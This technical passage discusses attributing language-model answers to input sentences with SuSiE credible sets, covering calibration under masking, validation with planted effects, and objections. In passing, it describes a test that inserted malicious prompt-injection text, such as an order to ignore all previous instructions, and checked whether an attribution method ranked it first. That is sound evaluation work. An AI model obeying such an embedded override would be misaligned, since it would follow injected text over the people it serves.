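Deleting almost any sentence changes a language model's probabilities slightly. Many small genetic effects made SuSiE overconfident in UK Biobank, and small effects could do the same here. With enough queries, the PIP of almost every sentence would approach 1. SuSiE-inf may be a better choice because it allows for a background of small effects. The analyst should also state how large an effect has to be to matter, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with their factor of two.

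### When masking disturbs the model's confidence

Masking can make a model's probabilities unreliable. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that common classifiers lose this property when someone masks their inputs, and that this affects the explanations. (This is the calibration of the model itself. A credible set could have the wrong probability even if the model were perfectly calibrated.)

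One test used a credit data set and masked inputs by replacing them with their averages. A standard network's largest calibration error across masking levels was 0.48, where 0 is perfect. The usual remedy, which adjusts the model's confidence using unmasked cases, increased the error to 0.60. ReCalX, the method the paper proposes, reduced it to 0.05.

ReCalX divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes the model less confident but does not change which answer it ranks first. ReCalX uses a different temperature for each level of masking, so it can reduce confidence more when 80% of the inputs are masked than when 10% are. It needs only a few hundred labelled cases to choose the temperatures.

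Decker and colleagues then compared explanations with and without the correction. In one test, they removed the three highest-ranked inputs from a data set and retrained the model. Its loss, a measure of error, rose by 33% when the ranking came from the corrected model and by 24% when it came from the original. For image classifiers, the corrected explanations changed less when the researchers altered the image very slightly. An earlier paper by the same team, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), found that the corrected explanations were also closer to the parts of an image people consider important.

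These results are good evidence that the correction helps find informative inputs, but weaker evidence about what the original model used. The first test trains new models, so it measures what the task requires, and people's opinions about an image may differ from what the classifier used. The correction also replaces the model's actual outputs under masking with adjusted ones. An analyst who wants to know how the deployed model behaves should keep the original outputs, or at least report both.

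They prove a limit on how far poor calibration can distort an individual explanation, but at 95% confidence the limit is too loose to rule anything out. The limit on the average squared error is at least 4.9, while the squared error can never exceed 4 because Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1.

For long texts, the correction would probably make little difference to a credible set. If an analyst deletes each of 98 sentences with a probability of one half, nearly all queries delete between 40% and 60% of the text, so they would need similar temperatures. In a model with two possible answers, dividing every log-odds value by the same number changes the effect sizes but not the PIPs, provided SuSiE estimates the effect sizes from the data. The correction matters more with a dozen inputs, because the masked share then varies from about 20% to 80%. It also matters for Shapley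 values, which combine light and heavy masking.

### Checking the probabilities

The main advantage of credible sets is that an analyst can test whether their probabilities are right. The most direct test is to plant effects in known places, as Wang and colleagues did when they generated artificial outcomes from real genotypes. For a language model, an analyst could add 20 irrelevant sentences to an article, choose three at random, and raise the recorded log-odds by a fixed amount whenever one of the three was present. The outputs would still contain the model's real interactions, but the analyst would know which of the added sentences had an effect.

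The next step would be to repeat this with many articles, group the added sentences by PIP, and compare each group with the truth. Of the sentences with PIPs near 0.9, about nine in ten should be planted ones. Checking this to within five percentage points takes about 140 such sentences. Checking that 95% sets have 95% coverage, to within three points, takes about 200 sets. The added sentences might slightly affect the model by themselves, so the planted effects should be clearly larger than any the analyst finds without planting.

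Planting the effects in the training data, as Sharma and colleagues did with simulated SNPs, is less reliable because the network may learn to use a correlated input instead. An explanation that correctly described the network would then look wrong.

Published tests of attributions for text mostly check the ranking. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into the text, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and ContextCite ranked the inserted text first more than 95% of the time. This test has a known answer, but the inserted text had a very strong effect. Pan and colleagues used 200 questions for which people had marked the sentences that support the answer. With 40 queries, CAMAB's top-ranked sentence was one of the marked sentences 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP. But the model may have used other sentences or relied on its memory. Neither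 test shows whether a stated probability of 90% is correct.

Two further checks need no planted effects. The analyst can shuffle the outputs among the masks and fit SuSiE again. Shuffling breaks any real connection between masks and outputs, so any credible set SuSiE then returns is false. The analyst can also use the replication failure rate to compare results from a few queries with results from many. If the PIPs from 60 queries are calibrated, few of the sentences with a PIP above 0.9 should fall below 0.1 after several thousand new queries. This check is stricter than the one in UK Biobank because the second batch of queries need not include the first, and the analyst can make it as large as the budget allows.

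More queries cannot reveal the influence of anything the analyst never masks, just as a larger sample would not have revealed the unmeasured repeat expansion in FinnGen. In a language model, this could be the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. If a sentence affects the answer only because of such an instruction, the credible set will contain the sentence but not the instruction.

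### Objections to reporting sets

Credible sets are most useful when an analyst can run only a few queries. A ranking doesn't show whether it came from 32 queries or 3,000, whereas a credible set gets larger when the evidence is weak. A credible set also keeps candidates together when the data show that one of them matters but not which one. In that situation, separate intervals around the candidates' scores would often all include zero, as in Spector and Janson's example of two correlated variables.

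This advantage mostly disappears when the masks are independent and there are plenty of queries, because the estimated effects are then almost uncorrelated. Separate intervals lose little information in that case and are easier to explain. Credible sets are worth the extra work when there are more inputs than queries, or when the analyst has to keep the masks correlated.

Some sets will be too long to use. A list of 40 sentences does not help a reader check an answer, and a refusal notice with ten possible reasons would help an applicant little. But shortening the list without more evidence would only hide the uncertainty. Geneticists often have to accept long sets because new data are expensive, but an analyst of a fitted model can usually run more queries instead. The formula above gives a rough estimate of how many are needed.

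The results also depend on the prior, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. If every unit starts with the same probability, splitting a paragraph into ten sentences but treating a table as one unit makes the paragraph ten times as likely as the table to contain the important information. An informative prior could do more harm. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) uses a language model to judge in advance which variables are likely to matter, and warns that the model must not have seen the data. Asking a model which sentences it had used and then treating its answer as the prior would be especially risky, since Javadov and colleagues found that models give unreliable accounts of which inputs they need.

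More queries can usually correct a bad prior. Suppose the masks are independent, the effect is 0.3, and the prior favours the wrong sentence by 100 to 1. If the analyst already knows the effect's size and direction, about 50 queries provide enough evidence, on average, to cancel that prior. SuSiE has to estimate both, so it needs about 100. If the masks have a correlation of 0.95, both figures rise to about 1,000. As in genetics, the analyst should also report the PIPs with and without the prior, which takes no extra queries.

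An analyst can check a 95% credible set for a fitted model's decision by defining the truth as the result of a much larger number of queries. For causes in the world, there is often no ground truth to check against. The truth defined this way depends on the masking method. Deleting a sentence and replacing it with a neutral one are different experiments, and a set that is well calibrated for one may be wrong for the other. The 95% therefore has a clear meaning only if the analyst states which experiment it describes.

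The most serious objection to credible sets is that they can give false assurance. A 95% set doesn't show that the answer is probably correct, that the listed sentences support it, or that a listed input causes the outcome in the world, but a reader who sees "95%" may think it does. The probability could also be wrong, because SuSiE assumes that effects are additive and that few inputs matter. The sets could look ordinary even if the fit leaves 84% of the variation unexplained, as in the example with five copies.

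Attribution scores carry many of the same risks and don't include a probability that anyone could check. But a wrong probability can do more harm than none if people stop investigating because of it. Until someone has run the tests with planted effects, an analyst should use the sets as a list of inputs to test next and not present the 95% figure to the people affected by a decision. If the fifth step is feasible, its results should replace the sets in the final explanation.
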